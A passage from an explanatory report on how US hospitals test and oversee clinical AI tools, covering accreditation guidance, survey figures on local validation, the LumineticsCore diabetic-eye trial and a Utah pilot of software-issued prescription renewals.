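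In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advised hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI tools, test them for risk and bias, monitor them in use, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

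A federal analysis of 2024 survey answers found higher rates. Roughly four in five hospitals that used predictive models reported some accuracy checks and some evaluation after introduction. Both surveys relied on hospitals' descriptions of their own practices, and a hospital could answer yes after a careful silent trial or a brief look at the supplier's dashboard. The figures therefore probably overstate how many hospitals would detect a failing model.

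Good local testing can catch failures that the other rules miss, as it did with the first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan. But that hospital had an unusually strong research team. A small hospital with no model cards and few data specialists may have to rely on the supplier's claims.

### Systems that act without a clinician

LumineticsCore, the diabetic-eye system described at the start, had to meet a higher standard than most image readers because no specialist checks its results. Its manufacturer ran a prospective trial at ten American primary care sites, with accuracy targets set in advance. Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2018 that the system's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%, and the FDA authorised it that year under its earlier name, IDx-DR.

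If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, those figures would mean about 13 missed cases and about 81 unnecessary referrals. Ordinary clinic staff took the trial's photographs, so the trial could reveal problems with image quality that a test on stored photographs would miss. It didn't test whether fewer patients went blind. The system also isn't designed to detect all other eye diseases.

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The state waived some of its usual rules for the pilot and excluded drugs with a high potential for abuse. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could issue renewals in that class on its own.

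Renewing a prescription is usually safer than starting one, and patients may be harmed if they run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. The doctors' review of 250 renewals should catch frequent mistakes, such as the wrong dose. But even if they found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%.

The reviewers may also miss the same problems as the software. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney problem, a doctor who reads only the same answers and records can't see it either. To find those errors, the state would have to follow patients after their renewals and compare them with similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.
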